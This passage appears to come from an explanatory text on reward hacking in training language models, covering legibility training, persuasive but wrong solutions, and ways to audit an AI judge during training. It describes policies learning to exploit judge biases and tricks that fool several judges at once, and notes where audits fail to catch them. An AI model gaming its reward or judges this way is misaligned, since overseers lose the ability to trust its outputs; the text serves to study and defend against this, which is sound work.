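Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted to train a large model to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. For comparison, they trained a policy only on whether its answers were right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one judged them less accurately than before the training. Rewarding only correct answers therefore keeps a policy from learning to persuade, but it doesn't make the policy's work clear.

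When training included the small judge, the helpful solutions became more accurate and stayed readable. People judged them faster and more accurately in later rounds, although nobody had trained the policy on human opinions. But the policy was less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax.

In the helpful role, the policy had to be right and convincing to earn a good reward, so a persuasive error gained it nothing. The known answers provided that protection, not the small judge. When nobody has such answers, rewarding work that a weak reader finds convincing is ordinary training on a judge, with all its problems. Requiring a checkable format isn't enough to solve this, as Kenton and colleagues found with numbered steps.

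### Auditing the judge during training

Developers can leave the reward unchanged and regularly check whether the judge is still reliable. The simplest check uses questions with known answers that the policy never trains on. Each time, the developer recalculates the judge-truth gap and the false-positive rate, and a rise in either is a warning.

For mathematics this takes almost no effort. For open-ended work, experts have to grade a sample. If they grade 200 outputs and about 60% are good, their estimate of that share will usually be within 7 percentage points of the truth. They would easily notice if the gap grew from 6 points to 29, but not if it grew from 6 to 10. At 15 minutes per output, one such audit takes 50 hours. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many outputs, or 200 hours. Experts who hurried could be misled, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were.

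A stronger AI judge costs less. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* grades test outputs with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the share of items that the training judge credits but the stronger one rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel in a similar way, with at least 900 gradings at each check. Such audits reveal errors that only the training judge makes. They can miss a trick that works on both judges, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and they can't expose an omission in a checklist that both judges use. An audit should therefore include some grading without the checklist and some by people.

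Researchers can also test whether a warning system works by giving a judge a known bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and observe a policy learning to exploit the bias. Because they know the bias, they can identify when the exploitation starts, and they explore whether an AI agent can detect that moment from the training logs. A detector that finds deliberately introduced biases may still miss the subtler, overlapping biases of an ordinary judge.

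Audits detect advocacy but don't remove the reward for it, so their value depends on how developers respond. Developers can stop training or go back to an earlier version of the policy. If they instead keep adjusting the judge until the audit looks good, they start selecting for policies that pass the audit. That pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training, but it is a reason to hold back some questions and experts for a final check.
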